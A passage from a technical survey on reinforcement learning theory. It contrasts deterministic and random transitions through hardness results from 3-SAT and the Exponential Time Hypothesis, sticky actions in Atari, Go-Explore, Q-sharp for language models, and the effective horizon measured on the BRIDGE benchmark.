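| Wu and colleagues | completeness | d⁴H³/ε² | 4 × 10⁷ | over all states and actions |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | completeness | more than d⁶H⁶/ε² | over 4 × 10¹² | over the actions in one state |
| Ke and colleagues | realizability for all policies | d²H⁴/ε² | 4 × 10⁶ | over the actions in one state |

### Where random transitions break these methods

Under completeness, the agent can no longer fit the weights exactly. One observed next state gives only a noisy estimate of the average in the Bellman equation, so the fitted weights contain errors even within the span of the data. Wu and colleagues' agent would have to add noise within that span as well, and the growth in the weights would no longer be harmless. Algorithms for other problems cap values at the largest possible total reward, but a linear function capped this way is no longer linear.

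Gaps in the policy cover also grow over the episode, because if the cover misses a direction at one step, the agent may miss more directions at the next. In some other large problems, one can argue that the agent can ignore states that no policy reaches often, but Mhammedi and colleagues explain that this argument isn't available under completeness.

In Frozen Policy Iteration, random transitions can make a record out of date. Suppose the hall's left door leads at random to the red or the blue room. The agent goes left, reaches the red room, and records the total reward. Its action in the red room is frozen, but its policy in the blue room may still change, which could change the Q-value of the left door.

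Better access to the environment removes the difficulty, as it did for the leaking graph. Under completeness, least-squares value iteration with a generative model needs only polynomial time and data, even when transitions are random. Under realizability for all policies, polynomial-time algorithms exist for agents that can restart from visited states.

In 2024, Golowich and Moitra found an algorithm for online access that handles random transitions under completeness if there are few actions. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, it uses bonuses designed to keep the Bellman equation linear. Its running time and sample complexity are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, but the exponents grow in proportion to the number of actions A, which can be acceptable for two or three actions but not for twenty. The algorithm also needs a limit on the weights of the Q-functions, which completeness alone doesn't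 provide. Mhammedi and colleagues still described the general case as open in July 2026.

### Problems that stay hard to compute

Deterministic transitions don't guarantee fast computation under the weaker assumption that only V* and Q* are linear. A polynomial number of samples is enough in this setting, but Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no randomized algorithm can find a good policy in polynomial time unless NP = RP. This holds even with deterministic transitions, a fixed start, two actions and a generative model. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. RP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time with no false "yes" answers and a limited chance of a false "no".

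The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an MDP. A 3-SAT formula has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. In the MDP, each state is an assignment. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses which of its three variables to flip. A solution must satisfy this clause, so at least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to that solution. (For the version with two actions, Kane and colleagues split each choice among three into two steps.)

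The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution, so a good policy finds it. If time runs out first, the agent gets a random reward with a probability that depends on its distance from the solution. This reward keeps the value functions linear, as in the hard problem by Weisz and colleagues, but it is so rare that a polynomial-time learner almost never sees it. We can therefore run the learner on a formula without knowing the solution, report a reward of 0 whenever time runs out, and check whether the learner finds a satisfying assignment. A fast learner would thus let us quickly solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution, and an older theorem extends this to all of NP.

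The noise is essential here too, because the person running the learner couldn't report exact rewards without knowing the distance to the solution. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that Wen and Van Roy's method solves the version with exact rewards in time of order dH. The hardness result is also compatible with the three polynomial-time algorithms because, unless NP = RP, the MDPs built from formulas can't all satisfy the stronger assumptions those algorithms need.

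### The refuted hypothesis

To bound the computing time more specifically than "not polynomial", both papers assume the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm can decide 3-SAT in time 2^(cv). Under this assumption, the 2022 paper derives a lower bound of roughly d^(log d/log log d), which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The 2023 paper uses a different MDP, in which the final rewards are exponentially rare, and derives a lower bound exponential in min(d, H)^(1/4), as well as one exponential in √H for problems with a very large number of features. The exponents in these two bounds omit logarithmic factors.

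In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a power of order v·log log v/√(log v), times a polynomial. This exponent grows more slowly than v, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cv) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm, which also refutes the randomized hypothesis because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that flips no coins.

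The quasi-polynomial bound of 2022 and both exponential bounds of 2023 are therefore no longer supported. The theorems remain correct as conditional statements, but their premise is false. The result based on NP and RP still holds, because the new running time is far from polynomial. The known algorithms for this problem, whose running time is exponential in min(d, √H), also remain valid. The lower bounds on sample complexity in the earlier sections are unaffected, since they concern the number of observations and do not depend on assumptions about computing time.

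The bounds that lost their support may still be true. The 2022 proof shows that a learner faster than its bound would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in time 2^(O(v/log v)). The new algorithm is slower than that for large v, so it does not rule out the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm solves these formulas in time 2^(O(v/log v)). That hypothesis would restore the quasi-polynomial bound, but there is now less reason to trust hypotheses of this kind.

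None of this makes the puzzles easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A faster 3-SAT solver also wouldn't automatically give a faster learner, because the proofs turn formulas into MDPs, not MDPs into formulas.

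## How much randomness practical training tasks contain

Many standard reinforcement learning tasks are random only in their starting state. The table shows where randomness enters in some common ones.

| Task | Next state | Reward | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, original settings | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Atari games with a random wait at the start | fixed | fixed | random |
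| Atari games with sticky actions | random | random | fixed |
| MuJoCo control | fixed | fixed | random |
| MiniGrid and Procgen | fixed | fixed | random |
| Chess or Go against a fixed deterministic program | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Poker | random | random | random |
| Physical robots | random | random | random |
| Language models, one answer per prompt | fixed | fixed or random | random |
| Language models with users or changing tools | random | fixed or random | random |

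An Atari game with its original settings is a fully deterministic MDP. MuJoCo, MiniGrid and Procgen fit the setting of Wen and Van Roy, in which rewards are exact and starting states vary. Training a language model on noisy ratings of its answers fits only the looser definition used by Ke and colleagues, which also allows random rewards. Besides restricting randomness, most of the theorems assume a small number of states or exactly linear value functions, and none of these tasks is sure to satisfy either assumption.

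### Memorized sequences in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a research platform that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console in an emulator. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the console had no source of randomness. In almost all games, every episode starts in the same state and the same sequence of actions always has the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence and ignoring the screen.

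Some of the same researchers had built an algorithm, the Brute, that does this. It treats the entire history of an episode as the state and stores every history it has seen in a tree. One visit to each branch is enough to know its outcome. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

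Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to make this strategy fail. At every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's choice with probability 25% and repeats the action it executed in the previous frame. They compared the Brute with DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, after 50 million frames of training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
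|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score hardly changed. A third algorithm, which used hand-designed features, lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, so sticky actions can also hurt agents that look at the screen. The Brute did badly in Freeway even without sticky actions. It treats every history as a new state, so it can't apply what it learns in one branch to another and has to search a tree like the one in the worst-case proof.

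A new action starts on time with probability 75%, and the average delay is only a third of a frame. According to the platform's current documentation (Farama Foundation, *Environment Specifications*), 25% was the highest setting at which human testers noticed no lag. But an agent that replays a memorized sequence can't react to delays. If the sequence changes action 100 times, the probability that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3 trillion.

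An older remedy was to make the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game, which randomizes only the starting state. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well, since they can store a separate sequence for each start, and that the wait has no effect in Freeway. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is another option, but it can ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump takes the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge, and the emulator will probably have stopped repeating the jump by then.

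Sticky actions make both the transitions and the rewards of the MDP random, and its state has to include the last action the emulator executed. Atari tasks with and without sticky actions are both still in use. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists two registered versions of each game, one with a 25% chance of repeating the last action and one without, and describes the one without as the most popular. Results on "Atari" can come from either setting, and results from different settings aren't directly comparable, because sticky actions usually lower the scores of standard agents (*Dopamine*, 2018).

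### Simulated physics, generated levels and opponents

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that researchers use to train simulated robots to walk, run and grasp. Its simulations are deterministic, according to the *Simulation* chapter of its manual. Ke and colleagues note that the randomness in the usual tasks comes mainly from the reset at the start of each episode. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, for example, a two-legged runner starts each episode with small random changes to its position and velocity, then moves for 1,000 steps.

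According to the manual, many physical systems amplify tiny differences exponentially, so two simulations that start almost identically soon diverge. A list of actions that works from one starting position may therefore fail from a nearly identical one. The agent needs a policy that responds to the state, even though nothing random happens after the start.

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Procgen is a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Laidlaw and colleagues describe MiniGrid as deterministic after the initial state, and they converted 55 individual Procgen levels into fully deterministic MDPs. Procgen training normally uses many levels, and drawing one at random amounts to starting from a random state. The agent then has to learn a policy that also works on levels it has never seen, so it can't rely on a memorized list of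 actions.

The rules of chess and Go involve no chance, but the agent's next state also depends on the opponent's reply. The transitions are deterministic if the opponent always replies to a given position in the same way, and random if it picks among several replies at random. If the opponent is also learning, as in self-play, the transition probabilities change during training, so the task is no longer a single fixed MDP. In games with dice, the transitions are random whatever the opponent does.

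Physical robots have all three kinds of randomness. Their wheels slip, their sensors are noisy, and, according to Machado and colleagues, communication between the agent and the robot can have unpredictable delays. Training on a physical robot is slow and can damage it, so engineers often train in a simulator first. Much of the learning for a random task can therefore take place in a deterministic simulator.

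### When a deterministic system looks random

A task can be deterministic and still look random to an agent that sees only part of the state. On the Atari console, the contents of the 128-byte memory and the joystick input determine what happens next, but a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is and not which way it is moving. If the ball is equally likely to be moving left or right, the agent can only guess which way it will go in the next frame. Atari agents usually receive the last few frames together, which reveals the direction of motion. Some games also draw objects only on every other frame, so agent designers often merge two successive frames into one.

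A card game hides much more of its state. Shuffling fixes the order of the cards, so every later draw could be described as a deterministic transition from a random start. But the players can't see the order, so each draw looks random to them.

Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a deterministic formula to an initial number called the seed, so every transition in a simulated MDP is deterministic if the state includes the seed. This resembles the way Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues split a random MDP into deterministic worlds. Including the seed doesn't make learning easier, because the theorems for deterministic transitions require the agent to see the whole state, and the agent doesn't see the seed. The agent can treat the task as deterministic only if the seed is the same in every episode, and then it can also memorize the supposedly random events.

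Engineers who train robots in simulation for real-world use sometimes change the friction or masses from one episode to the next. If the agent can't observe these values, it faces the same kind of uncertainty as the card player, although it can learn about them during the episode from how the robot moves.

### Go-Explore: exploring without noise, then training with it

Go-Explore uses determinism deliberately. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, developed it for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. The first phase runs in a deterministic emulator:

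1. The algorithm picks a promising situation from an archive of those it has already reached.
2. It restores the emulator to that exact state.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it has found a better route to an old one, it replaces the stored route.

To decide whether a situation is new, the algorithm shrinks the screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels and compares it with those in the archive. It needs no neural network in this phase. It could also return to a situation by replaying the stored actions, but restoring a saved emulator state cut the number of simulated steps by a factor of at least ten.

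The result is a list of actions that would fail in a game with noise. In the second phase, a standard learning algorithm trains a neural network in a game with sticky actions and random waits. Training starts near the end of a recorded run, where the next reward is close. Each time the network does at least as well as the recording from the current starting point, that point moves a little earlier in the run. This continues until the network can play from the beginning.

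In the first phase, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Training succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single recording, but in all five attempts with ten recordings each. The final networks averaged 43,763 points under noise, almost four times the previous record, and completed the first level in 99.8% of test games. However, most earlier algorithms faced randomness throughout training.

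This led to a debate about whether the comparison was fair. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish tasks that are random only when the trained policy is used from tasks that are also random during training. If a good simulator exists, they see no reason in principle to add noise to it while the agent is exploring. An agent that has to learn directly in the real world can't choose to train without noise.

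In terms of the tabular rate SA/ε², the first phase explores while a single visit is still enough to learn an outcome, and the second handles noise but starts from places where rewards are easy to find. A later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), applied this two-phase method to a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's first phase found solutions for all four shelves in about 20 million frames, and after the second phase the arm succeeded in 99% of trials.

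The method can fail if the recorded run depends on luck. Suppose a door leads to a treasure once in a thousand tries, and happens to do so in the deterministic simulator. The first phase would record a route that later training could not make reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues report that this was not a major obstacle in their experiments, but expect it to matter elsewhere. They give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces.

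The 2020 paper therefore includes a version that never restores saved emulator states. It trains a network to return to chosen situations, and can handle randomness from the beginning. When given information about rooms and positions, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with the previous record of 11,618. This shows that returning to earlier states is useful even without a deterministic emulator. With similar information, the two-phase version averaged 1,731,645. The two versions differ in more than their use of determinism, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the value of determinism exactly.

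### Language models

A language model that writes one answer to a prompt acts in an MDP with deterministic transitions, because each token it picks is added to the text so far. The model usually picks tokens at random, but that randomness comes from the policy. The environment adds randomness through the choice of prompt and sometimes through the reward, since two human raters may disagree about the same reply. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same answer the same reward every time. Because the state is only text, the trainer can return to any earlier point and continue from there, which gives the learner local access.

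Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the deterministic transitions to simplify a common form of training. The trainer wants high rewards but also wants the model to stay close to a reference model, usually the one from the previous stage of training. The objective is therefore the expected reward minus a penalty, which is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' choices, added up over all tokens. For deterministic transitions, the best achievable value from a text x is

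V(x) = η · ln(average of exp(R/η)),

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might complete the text, and R is the total reward from x onwards.

This formula, which Zhou and colleagues credit to earlier work, gives the value of the *optimal* policy using only samples from the *reference* model. With it, the learner's target stays the same throughout training, and learning that target is an ordinary prediction problem. Normally, a learner must estimate the optimal value of the next state before that of the current one, so its targets shift as its estimates change.

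In an example from the paper, the model can begin its answer in two ways. The first always earns a reward of 0.1. After the second, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. But for η = 0.1, the formula gives the second beginning a value of 0.70, compared with 0.1 for the first. This is because the trained model can raise the probability of the good continuation from 5% to 99.9%, for a penalty of about 0.30.

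The derivation works backwards through the text. At each step, exp(V/η) is the average, under the reference model, of exp(r/η) times the next step's exp(V/η), where r is any reward received in between. With deterministic transitions, these averages combine into a single average over complete answers. If the next state is random, the Bellman equation contains an average of V inside the exponential, so the steps no longer combine this way.

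Zhou and colleagues turn the formula into a learning algorithm with a guarantee. For rewards of 0 or 1, the class of candidate functions only has to contain the true success probabilities of the reference model. The algorithm doesn't need Bellman completeness or a small eluder dimension. Let p be the probability that the reference model reaches a correct answer after a given text and next token. Over K rounds of H episodes each, the total shortfall is at most of order

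A · (√(β · Σ(1 − p)/p) + β · max(1/p)),

where the sum runs over all rounds and steps, using the average of (1 − p)/p over the texts the current policy reaches and uniformly random next tokens. For a finite class, β is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate functions divided by δ.

Exploration still takes many rounds under this guarantee, because the bound grows with 1/p. If the reference model chooses uniformly at random in the 50-step tree, 1/p is about 10¹⁵. The guarantee is also loose for real vocabularies. With A = 100,000 tokens, H = 100, β = 10 and p = 0.05 everywhere, it ensures an average shortfall below 0.1 only after on the order of 10¹⁶ rounds. The theorem is more useful for showing which assumptions determinism makes unnecessary than for predicting how many rounds training will take.

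In experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters learned the values and steered Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 69.1% to 78.4%. An earlier method that used the reference model's average reward instead of the formula reached 77.8%. The formula's main advantage here was keeping the model closer to the reference model, with less than half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the earlier method.

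Tools and users can make the transitions random again. A calculator always returns the same result for the same input, so the transitions stay deterministic. Running the model's code also keeps them deterministic if the code itself is deterministic and the state includes any files it can read. But a search engine may return different pages tomorrow, and a user could reply to the same message in many ways. Suppose the second beginning in the example above is a question to a user, whose reply leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and a reward of 0 otherwise. The model can't influence the reply, so the true value of asking is 0.05, but the formula would still give 0.70 because it treats the user's replies as choices the model could learn to make.

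## Limited lookahead as an explanation of deep RL in deterministic tasks

Most deep learning agents for Atari games explore by taking random actions. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to find an optimal policy this way grows exponentially with H, even if the game is deterministic. These agents fail on some games, but in many others they find an optimal policy within a few hundred thousand steps. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property of deterministic tasks that would predict which ones an agent can solve.

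They tested two standard algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to predict the Q-value of each action. It stores past transitions and repeatedly moves each prediction toward the observed reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state. It explores ε-greedily, taking random actions with a probability that falls to 1% during training.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays a batch of steps by sampling from these probabilities, and training then raises the probabilities of actions that led to more reward than expected. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. PPO explores only through this sampling. Unlike R-MAX, neither algorithm directs the agent toward unfamiliar states.

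### Acting greedily on the value of random play

Suppose an agent knows the Q-function of the random policy and always takes the action with the highest value. In the original three-room house, random play earns 0.5 on average after going left in the hall and 0.3 after going right. The agent therefore goes left, which is optimal. It also picks the rewarded action in each colored room, so knowing the value of random play is enough to play perfectly in this house.

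This can fail when random play often misses a room's best reward. Suppose both actions in the blue room now pay 0.6. Under random play, going right in the hall is then worth 0.6 and going left is still worth 0.5, so the agent goes right and misses the reward of 1. It can correct this by looking one step further and assuming random play only after its second action. Going left is then worth 1 and going right is worth 0.6.

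To define this kind of lookahead, let Q¹ be the Q-function of the random policy. Each step of Q-value iteration (QVI) computes

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Qⁱ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over its actions a′. Qᵏ(s, a) is then the value of the best sequence of k actions that starts with a, followed by random play. An MDP is k-QVI-solvable if every policy that is greedy with respect to Qᵏ is optimal. The original house is 1-QVI-solvable, and the modified one is 2-QVI-solvable.

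Every fully deterministic MDP is H-QVI-solvable, because looking H steps ahead is a complete search, but some need all H steps. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a tree where one complete sequence of actions gives a reward of 1 at the end, while a different first action gives 3/4 immediately. With H − 1 steps of lookahead, the correct first action has an estimated value of only 1/A, so the agent chooses the immediate reward.

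### GORP and the effective horizon

A learning agent has to estimate these values from experience. Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP) does this with two settings, the number of lookahead steps k and the number of random continuations m. It fixes the actions of its final policy one at a time, from the first step of the episode to the last. To choose the action for step i, it does the following:

1. It lists all Aᵏ sequences of k actions.
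2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. Each episode begins with the actions already fixed for steps 1 to i − 1, continues with the sequence, and ends with random actions.
3. It averages the rewards from step i onwards over the m episodes.
4. It finds the sequence with the highest average and fixes that sequence's first action as the action for step i.

The second item relies on determinism, since replaying the fixed actions always returns the agent to the same state. Programmers judged moves by random continuations in backgammon and Go before deep reinforcement learning.

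GORP makes H decisions, each of which takes Aᵏ · m episodes of H steps, so the total is H² · Aᵏ · m steps. One can also write m as a power of A. With ten actions, for example, 1,000 continuations multiply the cost by as much as three more steps of lookahead. The effective horizon, E, combines the two:

E = k + log_A(m),

using the values of k and m that make this sum smallest while giving GORP at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. The sample complexity of GORP is then H² · A^E steps, compared with about H · A^H/2 for exhaustive search.

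In the original house, k = 1 and m = 1 are enough. The single random continuation after going left earns 1 with probability 1/2, and when it does, the agent correctly chooses left. The second decision involves no random continuation, so the agent always gets it right. The effective horizon is therefore 1, and GORP takes 2² × 2 = 8 steps. Trying all four lists of actions also takes 8 steps, so GORP has no advantage in such short episodes.

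For some tasks, no algorithm can do much better than GORP. One example is a tree with a single correct path that gives a reward every E steps. A learner has to find each stretch of E actions by trial and error, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this takes at least about 1/(2E) as many samples as GORP needs. In other tasks, deliberate exploration is far better. The 50-state chain has an effective horizon of nearly 50, because random play almost never reaches the end, yet R-MAX needs at most 100 episodes. The effective horizon therefore measures how hard a task is for agents that explore at random.

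### How many continuations are enough

Although the environment is deterministic, GORP faces an estimation problem of its own making, because its random continuations earn different amounts. The number it needs depends on how much the returns vary and how close the best actions are in value. If the MDP is k-QVI-solvable and no reward is negative, it is enough to have

m = 6 · ln(2HAᵏ) · max [Qᵏ(s, a) · V*(s) / gap(s)²],

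where gap(s) is the difference between the highest and next-highest values of Qᵏ in state s. The maximum covers all actions in the states that optimal policies visit.

The proof resembles the analysis of noisy coins. The remaining reward in a continuation is between 0 and V*(s), and its average is at most the largest Qᵏ(s, a), so its variance is at most the product of these two upper bounds. With this m, the chance that a given inferior sequence looks at least as good as the best one is at most 1/(2HAᵏ). GORP compares at most Aᵏ sequences at each of H steps, so the chance of any mistake is at most 1/2.

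This number is sufficient but often larger than necessary. For the hall of the house, the fraction is 0.5 × 1/0.2² = 12.5, so the formula gives 156 continuations, although one is enough. The formula also uses the worst state on any optimal path, even if GORP almost never reaches it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore computed a tighter bound for each task in their experiments. They worked backwards through the task's complete table of states, bounded the probability of each choice GORP could make, and searched for the smallest m that kept the total risk of failure below 1/2.

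### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

Three versions of a tree with two actions and 50 steps show what the effective horizon depends on. In each, a single sequence of actions is optimal.

In the sparse version, only the complete sequence earns a reward of 1. After a correct first action, random play finds the reward with probability 1/2⁴⁹, so GORP needs on the order of 2⁴⁹ continuations. The effective horizon is about 50, and GORP is no better than exhaustive search.

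In the dense version, each correct action gives a reward of 1 immediately, until the first mistake ends all further reward. A single continuation is now enough, because its return is at least 1 if its first action is correct and 0 otherwise. The effective horizon is therefore 1, and GORP takes 50² × 2 = 5,000 steps. The guarantees for R-MAX and for the covering length are still exponential, because both depend on visiting every state, and the tree has about 10¹⁵ of them. GORP visits at most a few thousand of these states in its 5,000 steps.

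The delayed version gives the same total reward as the dense one, but only at the end of the episode. When GORP chooses the action for step i, a wrong action leads to a final reward of i − 1, and the correct action leads to at least i. One continuation is again enough, although the agent has to wait up to 50 steps to see the result.

The delayed version distinguishes the effective horizon from an earlier idea, the effective planning window. Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) proposed the window in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* as a condition under which an agent only has to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, far fewer than H. Their condition allows random transitions and neural network policies, and they argue that popular Atari games satisfy it. Laidlaw and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the condition requires every episode to be optimal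 or cut short by a terminal state. They report that this doesn't really hold in any of the tasks they studied.

They therefore use their own version, in which the window W is the number of steps the agent has to search if it ignores all later rewards. The sample complexity is then at most H² · A^W steps.

| Rewards in the 50-step tree | Effective horizon | Planning window |
|---|---|---|
| one reward for the complete sequence | about 50 | 50 |
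| a reward for each correct action | 1 | 1 |
| the same total, paid at the end | 1 | 50 |

Distracting rewards also weaken an earlier bound, which Dann and colleagues derived for ε-greedy exploration. Suppose one route gives a total reward of H and another, which shares none of its actions, gives H − 1. A learner that has settled on the second route can improve only by changing every action at once, so the bound is exponential in H, even though the effective horizon is 1.

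Freeway is a real game with a short effective horizon. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. For a version with three actions and 50 steps, the general formula gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 1.8 × 10⁸ steps of experience. The worst case for H = 50 is about 10²⁵. The tighter calculation lowers the bound to 1.8 × 10⁷. In practice, GORP took 5.4 million steps, PPO 329,000 and DQN 40,000. The tighter bound is still hundreds of times the number of steps DQN took, but it removes most of the gap of about 20 orders of magnitude between the worst case and practice.

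### BRIDGE: complete tables for 155 tasks

Computing such bounds requires knowing every state and transition of a task. Even the number of states was unknown for many popular benchmarks, so Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE, with complete tables for 155 fully deterministic MDPs. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. The tasks have 3 to 18 actions and between a few dozen and tens of millions of states, and they last 10 to 200 steps.

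Their program keeps a queue of states with untried actions. Parallel workers take a state from the queue, restore the simulator to it, try an action, and record the reward and the next state in a table. A full Atari state takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million of them would fill more than a terabyte without compression. The program then merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same next states. Building and analyzing the table took from under a minute to about five days per task. *BRIDGE* (2023), the public release of the dataset, includes the tables and the results of the analysis.

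Each algorithm had five million steps to find an exactly optimal policy. PPO found one in 95 of the 155 tasks, and DQN in 117. The next table breaks down PPO's results by whether acting greedily on the value of random play is optimal.

| Greedy on random play is optimal | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 80 | 24 |
| no | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks that have this property and 29% of the others. Surprisingly, two thirds of the tasks have it, even though random agents play poorly. In the 50-step version of Freeway, for example, the random policy averages 0.14 crossings, while the best policy makes 6.

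Part of the explanation is that some tasks have the property by construction. In what Laidlaw and colleagues call a goal MDP, the only reward is a single point for reaching a goal before time runs out. Random play has some chance of success after any action that keeps the goal within reach, and none after any other. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value under random play therefore never puts the goal out of reach. All 33 MiniGrid tasks are goal MDPs. Of the other 122 tasks, 71 (58%) have the property.

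A task can still be hard when acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal, because the agent has to estimate those values. If random play reaches the goal with probability at least p whenever the goal is still within reach, the effective horizon is at most 1 + log_A(ln(2H)/p), which is large when p is tiny. BRIDGE includes a 15-step version of Montezuma's Revenge that has this property, but the random policy almost never finds the reward. The sample complexity bound is 4 × 10¹² steps, and PPO, DQN and GORP all failed to solve the task.

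### Predicting the sample complexity of PPO and DQN

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN took. The rank correlation is 1 if a bound puts the solved tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty, and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. The median ratio is the factor by which a bound is typically wrong.

| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median ratio, PPO | Median ratio, DQN |
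|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| R-MAX bound, SAH | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Steps taken by GORP | 0.79 | 0.65 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Steps taken by the other deep algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranks the tasks by difficulty better than any other bound. Its ranking matches PPO's slightly more closely than DQN's ranking does. The R-MAX bound is closer to the actual sample complexities, but it is a poor guide to which tasks are harder. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to R-MAX exploring deliberately, while PPO and DQN explore randomly.

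A separate test is whether the bounds predict if an algorithm will succeed at all. With the best cutoff, the effective horizon predicts this correctly for 86% of tasks, for both PPO and DQN. For PPO, this is a clear improvement on the next-best bound, the planning window (75%), and on always predicting success (61%). For DQN, it improves very little on the covering length and the planning window, which both reach 85%, while always predicting success is correct for 75% of tasks.

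The 155 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. Eight are versions of Breakout that differ only in length, and another eight are versions of Freeway. A high correlation across BRIDGE is good evidence about these benchmarks, but some games count several times toward it.

### Changing the rewards or the starting policy

A useful measure should also predict what happens when an engineer changes a task to make it easier. Reward shaping, a common change, adds small rewards for progress. The engineer chooses a function Φ that scores each state, and the agent receives an extra Φ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, each step toward the goal adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1. Shaping is meant to turn a task with sparse rewards into one with dense rewards without changing its optimal policy.

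Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 reward-shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, with bonuses for approaching the goal, opening doors and picking up objects. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in sample complexity. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 for the effective horizon and 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, it was 0.35 for the effective horizon and 0.70 for the planning window. The other bounds don't depend on rewards, so they always predict no change.

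The paper concludes that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, which is more than its results support. The effective horizon's predictions of this effect were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change was typically off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, because shaping made little difference in most of these tasks. The comparison also leaves out the tasks where shaping matters most, which are those that an algorithm could solve in only one of the two versions.

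Another common change is to start from a trained policy instead of a random one. GORP can do this by using the trained policy for its continuations. This gives a new effective horizon, which is shorter if the policy finds rewards more often than random play does. The test covered PPO on 82 tasks. For Atari, the starting policies imitated recorded human play, and for Procgen, they had been trained on 500 other levels. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon predicted the resulting changes accurately, while the covering length was far off. The worst case, the planning window and the R-MAX bound don't depend on the starting policy.

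### Short episodes and exact optimality

The tasks in BRIDGE are much shorter than the games people usually train on. Laidlaw and colleagues left out any version with more than 100 million states, which limited many Atari games to 10 steps. Each action lasts 30 frames, or half a second, so 10 steps cover only five seconds of play.

To test longer episodes, they ran all three algorithms on deterministic versions of seven Atari games, with up to 27,000 steps per episode. The tables for these games would be far too large to build, so they compared GORP's performance with that of PPO and DQN instead of comparing bounds. With one step of lookahead and a value of m tuned for each game, GORP beat both deep learning algorithms in two games and one of them in three more. This makes it plausible that similar reasoning applies to full games, but it doesn't show that their effective horizons are short.

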